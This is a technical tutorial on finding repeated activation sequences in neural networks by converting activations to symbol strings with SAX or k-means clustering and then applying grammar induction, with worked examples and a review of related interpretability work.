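# Finding repeated activation sequences in neural networks with symbol strings and grammar induction

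## What a repeated activation sequence is and how strings help find it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. When the network runs, it computes other numbers, called activations, as intermediate results between input and output. A long input produces a long sequence of activations. If part of that sequence recurs in nearly the same form, the network may have performed the same computation twice, so a list of these repeats would be useful to anyone studying how the network works. One way to find them is to replace the activations with letters and search the resulting string for substrings that occur more than once. The method for converting numbers to letters comes from time-series mining, the study of recorded curves such as heartbeats or electricity use, and the search method comes from text compression,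 where programs save space by storing a repeated substring only once.

### From text to a sequence of vectors

A language model works on tokens, which are sometimes whole words and more often pieces of words. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) gives the example of "guit" and "ar". Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model replaces that number with an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, which share the same design but each have their own weights. Each layer outputs a table with one row per token and one column per unit. A row is an activation vector, which many papers call a hidden state. The rows in order form the sequence of activation vectors at that layer. A single column is an activation trace, the values of one unit across successive tokens.

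At a layer with 2,048 coordinates, the table for a text of 10,000 tokens has about 20 million cells. Its rows almost never repeat exactly, because the layers of a transformer, the design behind most current language models, mix in information from earlier tokens. The word "bank" always has the same embedding, but a few layers later its vector differs from one sentence to the next. Anyone looking for repeats therefore has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

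The columns are hard to interpret too, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers often address this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct each activation vector by combining a few items from a large learned dictionary. These dictionary items are called features. A feature is active at a token when its value there is above zero or another stated threshold.

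### Searching without a hypothesis

Much research on neural networks starts with a task a person has chosen, such as adding two numbers, and looks for the parts of the network responsible. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) argues that this approach assumes a model divides up its work the way people divide up tasks. The paper instead starts by finding groups of neurons (single units) that are repeatedly active together across millions of varied prompts, then examines what each group computes. Many prompts remained unexplained, perhaps because the search missed some groups and perhaps because some computations depend on more than a few neurons.

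The same reasoning applies to patterns over time, except that order now matters. A group of neurons active together describes a single moment. A computation spread over several tokens, such as opening a quotation, keeping track of it and closing it, would leave a sequence of activations, and an unordered collection of such groups would not record that sequence. It is not yet known how much of a large model's computation takes this form, and searching for repeated sequences is partly a way to find out.

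### Motifs, repeats and the cost of comparing everything

A motif is a stretch of a continuous series that recurs approximately. "Approximately" can be made precise in different ways, and TSMD's *Motif Discovery*, part of the documentation of a project on time-series motifs, lists five competing definitions. Under one from 2002, the top motif is the stretch with the most non-overlapping matches within a fixed distance. Under another, from 2009, it is the closest pair of stretches in the whole series. More than a third of published methods look only for such pairs. A pair is not enough for work on networks, because if a network performs a computation forty times, we want to find all forty places where it does so.

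Direct search slides a window of fixed length along the series and compares each position with every other, which makes nearly 50 million pairs for a series of 10,000 steps. The usual measure compares the windows' shapes by subtracting each window's mean, dividing by its standard deviation, and taking the Euclidean distance between the results. For windows of m values, the squared distance is 2m(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two windows, so a perfectly correlated pair has distance zero.

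That count is for one window length, and the analyst rarely knows the right one. Ranade (2026) points out in *Panache* that a window breaks the event into fragments if it is too short and mixes the event with its surroundings if it is too long. The accepted method is to try every length in some interval, but existing programs cannot reuse work from one length at another. Trying fifty lengths therefore takes about 2.5 billion comparisons for a single trace.

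Faster algorithms have reduced this problem. When searching a series of five million samples for motifs of 51 lengths, the fastest exact program on an ordinary processor took 7.95 hours. Ranade's algorithm, which scans the series once and skips most pairs, found them in 6.0 minutes. Computing time is therefore a weaker reason to use strings than it used to be, at least for single curves. But these timings come from standard time-series collections, not from neural networks, whose activation vectors have thousands of coordinates that change together.

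Strings offer another way to handle the unknown length of a repeat. A repeat is a substring that recurs exactly in the symbol string, so there is no distance to compute, and a grammar-induction program can find repeats of different lengths in the same run. GrammarViz, an open-source tool for recorded curves, makes its string with a method called SAX and its grammar with a program called Sequitur, and both take time proportional to the length of the input. Exact matching can miss stretches that look alike, because two nearly equal values can fall on either side of a boundary and receive different letters.

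The grammar is context-free, which means it is a set of rewriting rules, each with one symbol on the left and a string on the right, that apply whatever the neighbouring symbols are. Linguists use such grammars to describe all the sentences of a language, but in compression the grammar generates exactly one string, the input. A rule B → bc means that B stands for bc, and the rule is useful because bc occurs at least twice. The right-hand side of a rule may contain symbols like B, so a long repeat can have shorter ones inside it.

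### The procedure in five steps

The whole job fits on ten tokens and one unit.

1. **Choose a signal and a step.** The signal can be one unit, one feature or the whole vector. A step is one position on the chosen time axis. Here the signal is a single unit, the step is a token, and the ten values are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8.
2. **Make symbols.** This is discretization, the replacement of continuous values by symbols from a finite set, the alphabet. Write a for anything below 0.3, c for anything above 0.7 and b for the rest. The alphabet has size three and the string is abccabcabc.
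3. **Induce a grammar.** The substring abc occurs three times, which justifies a rule R → abc. The whole string becomes RcRR.
4. **Map the rule back.** R covers tokens 1 to 3, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Each of these places is an occurrence. The values there are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, then 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, then 0.1, 0.4, 0.8: the same letters, and similar numbers underneath. An exact repeat in the string has led to an approximate motif in the trace, and one can now go and read the text at those tokens.
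5. **Test.** Shuffling the ten letters gives 4,200 different strings. In 22 of them some three-letter substring occurs three times without overlap, about one in 190, so chance is an unlikely explanation here, if letters in any order were equally likely to begin with.

Substrings can repeat by chance, and this becomes more likely as the string gets longer. An alphabet of three letters allows only 27 different three-letter substrings, so any string of thirty letters must contain one of them twice. Grammar induction programs do not filter out chance repeats by themselves. Re-Pair, for example, replaces the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols with a new symbol and continues until no pair occurs twice. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) notes that standard Re-Pair can build a substantial grammar even from a random string. A sequence that repeats more often than chance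 predicts may still only reflect a phrase that occurs three times in the text. Testing whether the network uses the pattern requires changing the activations during a run and observing the effect on the output.

### What one step can stand for

When each step is a token, the string has one symbol per token at a fixed layer, and a repeat means that the network went through the same series of coarse states at two places in the text. This choice gives the finest resolution along the text and is the most sensitive to wording. At the embedding layer, a repeat is only a repeated run of tokens. In higher layers, where vectors depend on context, a repeat across differently worded passages would be more interesting.

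A coarser step covers a window of tokens, for example by averaging their vectors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on the mean hidden state of an entire span. Its stated reason is that features that correspond to concepts often fire at scattered positions rather than on neighbouring tokens. A token-by-token string would show such a feature switching on and off, while a string of windows might show it as steadily present. The order of events inside each window is lost, so a repeat means a recurring sequence of topics or phases.

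Sentences are natural windows, but they vary in length. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) takes the final layer's state immediately after each sentence boundary and treats these states as a sequence. A repeat in this sequence might be a reasoning pattern, such as a calculation followed by a check and then a correction. A solution of sixty sentences gives a string of only sixty letters, so a search for long repeats needs many solutions.

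The last option is to follow one token up through the layers instead of moving along the text. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call this path vertical and the path of the newest token's state at a fixed layer horizontal. The vertical path has as many steps as the model has layers, often a few dozen, and each token gives its own string. If many tokens share a substring at the same depth, they passed through the same states at those layers. A substring that recurs at two different depths is much harder to interpret. Each layer has its own weights, so the same letters at layers 3 to 5 and at layers 20 to 22 come from different operations, even where the vectors look alike.

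### What has been tried on networks

*Symbol Grounding via Chaining of Morphisms* (Lian, Goertzel and colleagues, 2017) already describes writing a network's states as a string. It treats this as a case of symbolic dynamics, in which one divides the space of possible states into cells, gives each cell a letter and writes every trajectory as a word. The paper is concerned with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a state forward. It calls finding the cells that yield the simplest and most usable grammar "a tough problem". Goertzel and others had earlier mined frequent patterns from the states of DeSTIN, an image-recognition network, but each DeSTIN node already carried a cluster number, so the states were discrete by design. Those patterns also ran across regions of an image rather than through time.

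Researchers have used grammar induction on recurrent networks for longer, but with a different aim. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) is part of a line of work that tries to replace a network with a small automaton, a machine with a few states and fixed transitions between them. The automaton describes which sequences the network accepts, but doesn't list which stretches of activation were repeated.

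As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a use of SAX, Sequitur or GrammarViz on a network's activations. The closest work, *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM* (Gupta, Qureshi and Longo, 2024), uses SAX on the network's input instead. It turns the input series into letters, trains a small recurrent network on them, and then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the hidden states into the states of an automaton. On electricity-demand data with two classes, the best automaton agreed with the network on about 59% of the validation sequences, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, although the abstract describes the fidelity as high.

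Researchers have converted the activations of large models into symbols but have not yet inferred grammars from them. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) recorded a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it solved mathematics problems, and gave every token one of twelve labels. In one solution, the labels alternate between an algebra phase and a second-guessing phase ("Wait, we already added 6..."), a pattern that a grammar might capture in a rule. These labels come from a learned summary of 128 numbers. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu clustered the raw hidden states instead, the labels switched at seemingly arbitrary tokens, and a grammar program would probably find few useful rules in such a string.

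Two other projects from 2026 also turn activations into symbols. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) clustered the activations of small transformers into four symbols to study which symbol tends to follow which. *Lngram* (2026) converts hidden states into streams of integers so that the model can match short runs of them as a form of memory, and it does not try to interpret them. The only known run of the full procedure, called discrete sequence chunking, was done in 2025 on a small recurrent network, which is very different from a current language model.

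## Turning one activation trace into letters with SAX

SAX (Symbolic Aggregate approXimation) turns a recorded curve into a short string of letters. Eamonn Keogh and Jessica Lin invented it in 2002, and UC Riverside's SAX homepage lists later applications to hurricanes, panic disorder and the breathing of cellists. *TT-SAX* (Tan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to search databases for shapes that a user describes in plain language. All published measurements of SAX's performance come from ordinary recorded series, so we have to infer its behaviour on activations from the algorithm.

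### From numbers to letters

*Experiencing SAX* (Lin, Keogh and colleagues, 2007) gives the fullest account of the method. The user chooses the number of segments, w, and the alphabet size, a. SAX then converts a trace of n values into letters in three steps.

1. Normalize the trace. Subtract its mean from every value and divide by its standard deviation, so that the new mean is 0 and the new standard deviation is 1.
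2. Cut the trace into w segments of equal length and replace each segment by its average. Time-series researchers call this piecewise aggregate approximation, or PAA.
3. Give each average a letter. The boundaries between letters are called breakpoints, and they divide the area under the standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) into a equal parts. For four letters the breakpoints are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. An average below −0.67 becomes a, one from −0.67 up to 0 becomes b, and so on.

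The number of segments doesn't have to divide the length of the trace evenly. If ten values go into three segments, the fourth value counts one third towards the first segment and two thirds towards the second.

SAX uses the Gaussian to make all letters equally common. If the normalized values follow this distribution, each of the a intervals contains the same share of them. Lin and colleagues plotted stretches of 128 values from eight datasets against a Gaussian and found a close fit.

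Suppose a unit's activations over twelve tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 1.9, 2.3, 2.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8. Four segments of three tokens have the averages 0.2, 2.1, 0.1 and 2.0. The whole trace has mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.96, so after normalizing the averages are about −0.94, 1.04, −1.04 and 0.94. With a four-letter alphabet, the word is adad. A grammar program would find the substring ad, which occurs twice.

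### How a breakpoint can hide a repeat

The same four averages give different words with different alphabets. The middle column shows where the two low values, −0.94 and −1.04, fall.

| Alphabet size | Interval of the two low values | Word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | below −0.43 | acac |
| 4 | below −0.67 | adad |
| 5 | below −0.84 | aeae |
| 6 | split by the breakpoint at −0.97 | bfae |
| 7 | −1.07 to −0.57 | bfbf |
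| 8 | −1.15 to −0.67 | bgbg |
| 9 | −1.22 to −0.76 | bhbh |
| 10 | −1.28 to −0.84 | bibi |

With six letters, the repeat disappears. The breakpoint at −0.97 falls between the two low values and the one at 0.97 falls between the two high values, so the string becomes bfae, in which no letter repeats. The repeat reappears when the same trace is encoded with seven, eight, nine or ten letters.

Larger alphabets separate close values more often on average. If the values follow a Gaussian, two that are 0.1 apart get different letters about 10% of the time with four letters and about 28% of the time with ten. But the breakpoints move when the alphabet size changes, so a particular pair can be split at one size and share a letter at the next. A split pair always stays split if the new size is a multiple of the old one. Every breakpoint for six letters is also a breakpoint for twelve, so twelve letters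 split this pair again.

Gao, Lin and Brif (2020) met the same instability in *Ensemble Grammar Induction For Detecting Anomalies in Time Series* when they used SAX and a grammar to search a dishwasher's electricity use for an unusual cycle. Settings right next to the best one performed badly, so they ran many settings and combined the results. In *Advanced Machine Learning Techniques for Data Analysis and Processing*, Pappa (2026) describes another remedy, a variant called rSAX that keeps the alphabet but converts the same series several times, shifting the breakpoints slightly each time. Two values that get different letters in one version can then share a letter in another. Pappa reviewed 82 variants of SAX and found only two aimed mainly at this problem. That seems surprisingly few, though most users of SAX compare words by a distance, so words that differ only slightly still count as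 close.

### What the distance guarantee covers

That distance is called MINDIST. For two words Q and C, each standing for n values and written with w letters, it is

MINDIST(Q, C) = √(n/w) · √(Σ dist(qᵢ, cᵢ)²),

where the sum runs over the w positions. The letter distance dist is 0 if the two letters are the same or neighbours in the alphabet. Otherwise it is the gap between their intervals. With four letters, a ends at −0.67 and c begins at 0, so their distance is 0.67, and the distance between a and d is 1.34.

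MINDIST is never larger than the true Euclidean distance between the two normalized stretches. First, if two segments have averages that differ by d, the segments are at least √(n/w) · d apart, since any variation around the averages adds to the sum of squares. Second, two averages in non-neighbouring intervals must differ by at least the gap between those intervals. In the example, the first segment has the letter a and the second has d. Their MINDIST is about 2.3, and their true distance is about 3.4.

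Someone looking for stretches within a distance of 2 can therefore discard every pair with a MINDIST above 2 without losing a true match. However, the true distance can be large even when MINDIST is 0, and Gao and colleagues warn that two stretches with the same word may be far apart.

Grammar induction matches only identical symbols, so it does not use MINDIST. In the word bfae, written in a six-letter alphabet, the halves bf and ae have a MINDIST of 0 because b is adjacent to a and f is adjacent to e. Their true distance is about 0.49. A search by MINDIST would have kept this pair, but exact matching misses it.

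Some reassurances in the SAX literature therefore do not apply to exact matching. Lin and colleagues write that non-Gaussian data make SAX slightly less efficient but never incorrect. That is true of MINDIST, whose bound holds wherever the breakpoints lie, but exact matching has no such guarantee. They also prefer five to eight letters based on a trade-off between storage and the tightness of the bound, which is little help in choosing the best alphabet size for finding repeats.

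Their own motif search doesn't require exact matches either. It uses random projection, a technique from the study of DNA. The program picks a few letter positions at random, groups the words that agree at those positions, and repeats this with other positions. Two words that differ in one letter are grouped together whenever that letter's position isn't picked. The program then checks the candidates against the raw data. This method tolerates noise better than a grammar does, but the user has to set the window length beforehand and gets no hierarchy of rules.

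### Sliding windows and numerosity reduction

In the example, the whole trace was normalized once and each segment became one letter. Motif search usually applies SAX to a sliding window. The window moves along the trace one value at a time, and at each position the three SAX steps turn its contents into a word of w letters. Each word is one symbol in the string given to the grammar program. With a four-letter alphabet and four-letter words, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible symbols.

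Put a window of six tokens on the same trace, with two segments of three tokens and an alphabet of three letters. The seven window positions give

ac, bb, bb, ca, bb, bb, ac.

Neighbouring windows share all but one value at each end, so they often receive the same word. Left alone, these runs would fill the grammar with rules that match a stretch to itself one step later. Numerosity reduction collapses each run to its first word and notes the position:

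ac₁, bb₂, ca₄, bb₅, ac₇.

The word ac begins at tokens 1 and 7, so the repeat covers tokens 1 to 6 and 7 to 12, as before. The sliding window also fixes the six-letter case that failed above. Each window is now normalized with its own mean and standard deviation, so the averages in both are −0.99 and 0.99, and both windows become af.

Lin and colleagues report that numerosity reduction typically shortens the list of words by a factor of two or three, and by much more where the signal changes little. In Space Shuttle telemetry, one word covered 402 consecutive windows.

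It also lets one rule match repeats of different lengths. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the words ab, bc, aa appear at positions 1, 8 and 15 and again at 29, 34 and 40. The same rule covers both sequences, although the first takes 14 steps to reach its last word and the second takes 11. This looks useful for language models, because a quotation can be five tokens long or fifty. If the exact number of tokens matters to the computation, one has to recover it from the positions.

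When a segment average stays close to a breakpoint, the string alternates between two words, which breaks up a run of identical words. *Efficient Discovery of Variable-length Time Series Motifs with Large Length Range* (2018) avoids this by comparing the segment averages instead of the words and skipping any window within a set distance of its neighbour.

Normalizing every window separately discards level and size, which matters more for activations than for most recorded curves because the size of an activation often carries information. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and a rise from 1 to 20 can receive the same word, though the first may have no effect on anything the network does later. Lin and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare series with different offsets and amplitudes, which is surely right for heartbeats measured with differently placed electrodes. Normalizing the whole trace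 once and then sliding the window over the result keeps strong and weak events apart, but it misses patterns that recur at a different strength. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on a network.

### Sparse and skewed values

The values in many activation traces are far from normally distributed. For example, a sparse-autoencoder feature is zero at most tokens and positive at a few. Suppose a feature is 0 at 98 of 100 tokens, 2 at one token and 8 at another. After normalizing, the zeros become about −0.12 and the active values become about 2.3 and 9.7. With four letters and one token per segment, SAX maps every zero to b and both active values to d. The letters a and c never occur, and the string doesn't distinguish the activation of 2 from the activation of 8.

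Counting the letters is an easy way to check for this symptom. With four letters, each should make up about a quarter of the string, but here b makes up 98%. A grammar for such a string consists mostly of rules for runs of b.

The obvious remedy is to take the breakpoints from the data, for example by using empirical quantiles, which are found by sorting the observed values and cutting the list into *a* equal parts. Gupta and colleagues compared quantile, Gaussian and equal-width breakpoints and preferred quantiles, especially for skewed data and data with outliers, though they used SAX on their recurrent network's inputs and not on its activations.

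Plain quantiles also fail on a sparse feature. If 98% of the values are zero, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are all zero, so the three breakpoints coincide. It is better to reserve one symbol for "off" and compute quantiles from the active values only. *MAESTRO* (2025), a model for sensor data with gaps, similarly reserves an extra SAX symbol for missing readings. An inactive feature isn't missing data, but it also differs in kind from the other values, which justifies a separate symbol.

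For a unit that is skewed but not sparse, one can fit a smooth curve to the distribution of values and place the breakpoints so that they divide the area under the curve equally. Kloska and Rozinajova (2022), in *Towards Symbolic Time Series Representation Improved by Kernel Density Estimators*, tested this on 20 standard datasets by rebuilding each series from its letters and measuring the error. The average error fell from 0.43 for ordinary SAX to 0.34 with five letters, and from 0.24 to 0.20 with ten. The error with five letters nearly halved on recordings of people drawing or pointing a gun, but ordinary SAX did slightly better on several other datasets.

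Quantile breakpoints, which give each letter an equal share of the values, can hide repeats. With four letters, the earlier averages −0.94, 1.04, −1.04 and 0.94 become bdac, which has no repeat because the breakpoints split both the low pair and the high pair. *Distribution Agnostic Symbolic Representations for Time Series Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) offers an alternative called cSAX, which uses mean-shift clustering. This moves each value uphill towards the nearest peak in the distribution and gives one letter to all values that reach the same peak, so the boundaries tend to fall in the valleys, where there are few values to separate. In the example, cSAX would give one letter to the low values and another to the high ones, which would preserve the repeat. The paper tests cSAX on anomaly detection, where it improves on ordinary SAX, but the reasoning seems at least as good for repeats.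 cSAX would be the first method to try for a unit that switches between a few distinct levels.

Averaging distorts the distribution further, even when the original values are Gaussian. In *Creating a level playing field for all symbols in a discretization*, Butler and Kazakov (2012) averaged random values with standard deviation 1 in segments of 20. The averages had a standard deviation of only 0.23, because highs and lows within a segment cancel. The standard deviation of a smooth sine wave barely changed. In general, the variance of an average over m normalized values is (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m, where ρ is the mean correlation between pairs of values in the segment, so the variance stays at 1 only when ρ = 1.

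Because the breakpoints don't change, most of the averages fall in the middle letters. In one heart-rate series, with five letters and segments of 20 readings, nearly every segment received the same letter. Normalizing again after averaging corrects this, and it brought the letters of that series close to equal frequency. An activation that jumps from token to token has a low ρ, so the problem should be severe there, and it is worth normalizing again whenever a segment holds more than one token.

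### Flat windows

Normalizing a nearly constant window causes a different problem. Lin and colleagues give the example of a window with 31 zeros and a single 0.0001. Its standard deviation is so small that dividing by it turns the 0.0001 into a peak more than five standard deviations high. The last part of their Space Shuttle recording looks constant but contains tiny noise, and normalizing it window by window would produce large, meaningless patterns.

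Traces of sparse features consist mainly of such stretches if the values are not exactly zero, for example because the analyst reads the feature before applying its threshold. A string whose letters change most where the trace varies least is a sign of this problem. The analyst can confirm it by checking the range of raw values behind each of the most frequent words.

Lin and colleagues remedy this with a flatness threshold. If a window's standard deviation is below some small ε, they skip the normalization and write the middle letter throughout, such as cccccc for a five-letter alphabet. For activations, a sensible ε would be a fraction of the whole trace's standard deviation, because units differ widely in scale.

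But the rule treats all flat windows alike. A feature that is steadily on for forty tokens and one that is steadily off both give cccccc, although these are opposite conditions for a network. The "off" symbol also solves this problem if it is used for windows that are flat and near zero, and the middle letter is kept for windows that are flat and active.

### Spikes and slopes that averaging removes

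Averaging a segment loses information about how its values are arranged. *TSAX is Trending* (Muhammad Fuad, 2021) gives the example of the segments −6, −1, 7, 8 and 9, 3, 1, −5. The first rises and the second falls, but they get the same letter because both average 2. For language models, losing spikes is probably a more serious problem. A feature that marks the opening of a quotation may fire at only one token. If it reaches 5 there and is 0 at the nine tokens around it, the segment's average is 0.5, the same as for ten tokens of weak background activity. A large difference between a segment's maximum and its average shows that the letter misrepresents the segment.

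The simplest remedy is to skip averaging and treat each token as its own segment. The string then has one letter per token and keeps the noise that averaging would have smoothed. Pappa describes a variant, Altered SAX, that also skips averaging but records a letter only when it changes, along with the time of the change, which suits a feature that stays inactive for long stretches.

Other variants keep the segments and add letters. ESAX writes the minimum, the mean and the maximum of each segment, so a spike shows up in the maximum. 1d-SAX adds the slope of a line fitted to each segment, and Muhammad Fuad's TSAX adds a mark showing whether the segment trends up or down. TSAX classified series with fewer errors than SAX on 39 of 50 datasets.

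A slope measured inside one short segment can be mostly noise, though. Tan and colleagues tested several variants of SAX on 220 queries, such as a rapid rise followed by a stable stretch. They had a language model turn each query into a search pattern over the letters, then measured how much better the pattern was than random selection at finding the right days. Plain SAX scored 1.00, the same as random selection, while TSAX scored 1.01 and 1d-SAX scored 1.42. Their own version, which adds a second track of trend letters to the SAX letters, scored 2.42. Each trend letter compares the segment before with the segment after. The test measures how well a language model can use the letters to describe a shape, so the ranking may not hold for finding repeats.

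Each added letter also makes similar segments less likely to match exactly. If two similar segments agree on a single letter 90% of the time, they agree on three independent letters only 73% of the time. For features that fire briefly, it may be better to replace the average with the maximum, which adds no letters.

### Many units at once

SAX converts one trace at a time, so a layer with 2,048 units gives 2,048 parallel strings. A computation may involve several units without being clear in any single one. In that case, the separate strings contain many short, seemingly unrelated repeats, with no indication of which belong together.

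One can convert each unit's activation trace to letters separately, then look for repeats that coincide in time. *Discovering Subdimensional Motifs of Different Lengths in Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series* (2019) does this for ordinary recordings, applying SAX to each dimension and searching for motifs that occur in only some of them. One would expect such motifs in a network, where most units have no part in any given computation.

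One can also join the letters of all units at a step into one symbol. Pappa used these joint symbols to recognize human activities from body-worn sensors. With p units and a letters per unit, there are aᵖ possible symbols. Ten units with four letters each allow 1,048,576, about a hundred times the number of tokens in a text of 10,000. Few joint symbols would occur twice. Splitting also gets worse. If each of ten units independently keeps its letter 90% of the time, all ten do so only 35% of the time.

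Two older variants in Pappa's review reduce the number of symbols. SAX-PCA replaces the traces with a few weighted combinations that preserve most of the variation, then applies SAX to them. SAX-REPEAT writes each trace in letters, joins the letters at each step, and groups the joint symbols with k-means clustering until only the original number of symbols remains. Since clustering decides the final symbol, one can skip the letters for single units and cluster the activation vectors directly.

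## Turning whole activation vectors into symbols by clustering

Clustering gives each step one symbol for its whole activation vector. A program sorts the vectors into groups of similar ones, numbers the groups, and replaces each vector with its group's number. That number is the step's cluster code, and the codes in order form the string. With 64 groups, the alphabet has 64 symbols, however many units the layer has. The usual method is k-means, which is simple, but its results depend heavily on how the vectors are preprocessed.

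### How k-means works

K-means divides the vectors into k groups, each represented by a point called a centroid. It starts with k initial centroids and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centroid to the average of its assigned vectors and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. No round can increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their assigned centroids.

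Suppose a layer has two units, and a text of six tokens produces the vectors (0, 4), (4, 0), (0, 5), (5, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1). Let k be 2, with the first and third vectors as a poor choice of starting centroids. The first round leaves the third vector alone in its group, and the other centroid moves to the average of the remaining five vectors, (2.8, 2). The first and fifth vectors are now closer to (0, 5), so they join the third vector's group, and the groups don't change after that. If a stands for the group with the large first coordinate and b for the other, the string is bababa, and ba occurs three times.

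Real activation vectors need some preparation, and the whole job has five steps.

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average. Hidden states often have a large part in common, which hides the differences between them. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite direction. Subtract their average, (10, 0), and the cosine becomes −1.
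2. Scale them. One can divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction counts, or divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have equal influence.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions if there are too many to handle. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and keeps the first few.
4. Choose k and fit the centroids on a large sample of texts.
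5. Assign each step to its nearest centroid. The average and the centroids have to stay the same for every text, because otherwise code 7 in one text has nothing to do with code 7 in another.

The 2025 run on a small recurrent network did something different and clustered the values of each neuron separately.

### Euclidean or cosine distance

Euclidean distance depends on the direction and length of the vectors, while cosine distance depends only on their direction. If all vectors have length 1, the two measures rank pairs of vectors identically, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors.

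Cosine distance seems the better default for hidden states. Most current language models rescale each vector to a standard length before the next layer processes it, so a vector twice as long has much the same effect on what that layer computes. Length is worth keeping for the output of a single component inside a layer, because the network adds this output to a running total, and a longer vector changes the total more. Cosine distance also handles centred vectors close to zero badly, much as SAX does flat windows. The direction of such a vector is mostly noise, and dividing by its length hides how small it was.

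*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) includes a compromise option that groups vectors by direction and then gives each centroid the average length of its members. This is useful for putting a centroid back into the network in place of the original vector.

Even when all the activation vectors have length 1, Euclidean and cosine distance can give different symbols. A centroid is the average of the vectors in its group, so it is shorter when they are more spread out. Suppose a tight group has a centroid of length 0.9 and a loose group has one of length 0.5. A new vector has a cosine of 0.62 with the first centroid and 0.60 with the second, so cosine distance assigns it to the tight group. Its squared Euclidean distances to them are 0.69 and 0.65, so Euclidean distance assigns it to the loose group. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fit their centroids with ordinary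 Euclidean k-means but assign tokens by cosine, so a group's spread doesn't affect the final label. Using the software's default distance for both steps will give a somewhat different string.

### Common words and large coordinates

K-means minimizes a sum of squared distances over all tokens, so common tokens have the most influence on where the centroids go. Merging two groups of n₁ and n₂ vectors, whose centroids are a distance d apart, increases the sum by n₁n₂d²/(n₁ + n₂). For two rare groups of 50 tokens each, 10 units apart, the increase is 2,500. Splitting 5,000 commas into two equal groups only 1.5 units apart reduces the sum by about 2,800. With a fixed number of centroids, merging the rare groups and using the freed centroid to split the commas therefore gives a lower sum. The rare groups then share a symbol, so the string loses the difference between them, even if they were the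 interesting ones.

Hidden states carry a lot of information about the current word. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model, with six stories that change scene abruptly, for example from a soccer goal to a rainstorm to a library. In the raw hidden states, each "and" was more similar to the "and"s elsewhere than to the other words in its scene, by an average of 0.35 in cosine similarity. On a map of 10,000 tokens from exam questions, the hidden states grouped mainly by part of speech, and tokens from different exam subjects were mixed together. A repeat in a string made from such vectors may be little more than a repeated phrase or a common grammatical pattern.

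To make the clusters depend less on word identity, one can limit the number of examples of each word when fitting the centroids, or subtract each word's average vector from all its occurrences. Subtraction removes only the part of a word's effect that is the same in every context. A useful check afterwards is how well the word alone predicts the cluster code. If the prediction is nearly always right, the symbol string adds little information beyond the text.

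Coordinates with large variance can also dominate the clustering. Suppose 2,047 of a layer's 2,048 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 100. The last one then accounts for 83% of the average squared distance between two vectors, so k-means will group tokens mostly by that coordinate. Such coordinates occur in language models. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation solves the problem, though it also amplifies coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise. If the extreme values occur only at a few tokens, such as the first one in a text, it is simpler to leave those tokens out. Dividing each vector by its length doesn't help, since most of the length comes from the large coordinate. PCA doesn't help either, because it would make that coordinate the first component, with 83% of the variance.

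### How many clusters, and whether there are any

There is no agreed way to choose k, the number of clusters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu use 64 clusters and merge them into 12 groups, describing these numbers as a practical choice that keeps the results readable. Studies of reasoning have used as few as five clusters. K-means divides the vectors into k clusters whether or not they form natural groups. *Probing the Latent World* (2026), which converts a pre-trained model's internal vectors into symbols, similarly cautions that the conversion itself forces vectors into clusters and that the size of the codebook (the list of available centroids) affects the result.

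One study suggests that activation vectors may form few natural groups. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door, and recorded its hidden states while it reasoned about each move. They averaged the layer 15 states over each sentence, which gave 153,622 vectors of 2,880 numbers. They reduced a sample of 25,000 vectors to 100 principal components, which kept 78% of the variance, and scaled each result to length 1. One of the several clustering methods they tried was HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and leaves out the points between them. It left 77.1% of the sentences out of any cluster.

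That result would be close to useless as a symbol string. If each sentence independently had a 22.9% chance of being assigned to a cluster, three consecutive sentences would all be assigned only 1.2% of the time. Okcu and colleagues instead chose k-means with 12 clusters, partly because it assigns every sentence to a cluster. But if most sentences lie in a continuous cloud, k-means has to draw its borders through populated regions, so two sentences with nearly equal vectors can get different symbols. SAX breakpoints can separate nearly equal values in the same way.

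The twelve clusters also agreed poorly with a language model's labels for each sentence's function, such as reading the grid or solving the problem. The agreement was 0.131 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical groupings. Some of the labels were unreliable, so this figure probably understates the clusters' value. The clusters did carry some information about the agent's decisions. Okcu and colleagues located the point in each reasoning trace after which the preferred move no longer changed. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at these points, compared with 5.9% of control sentences from similar positions. Several clusters were also more common where the preferred move changed, whether the new move was better or worse.

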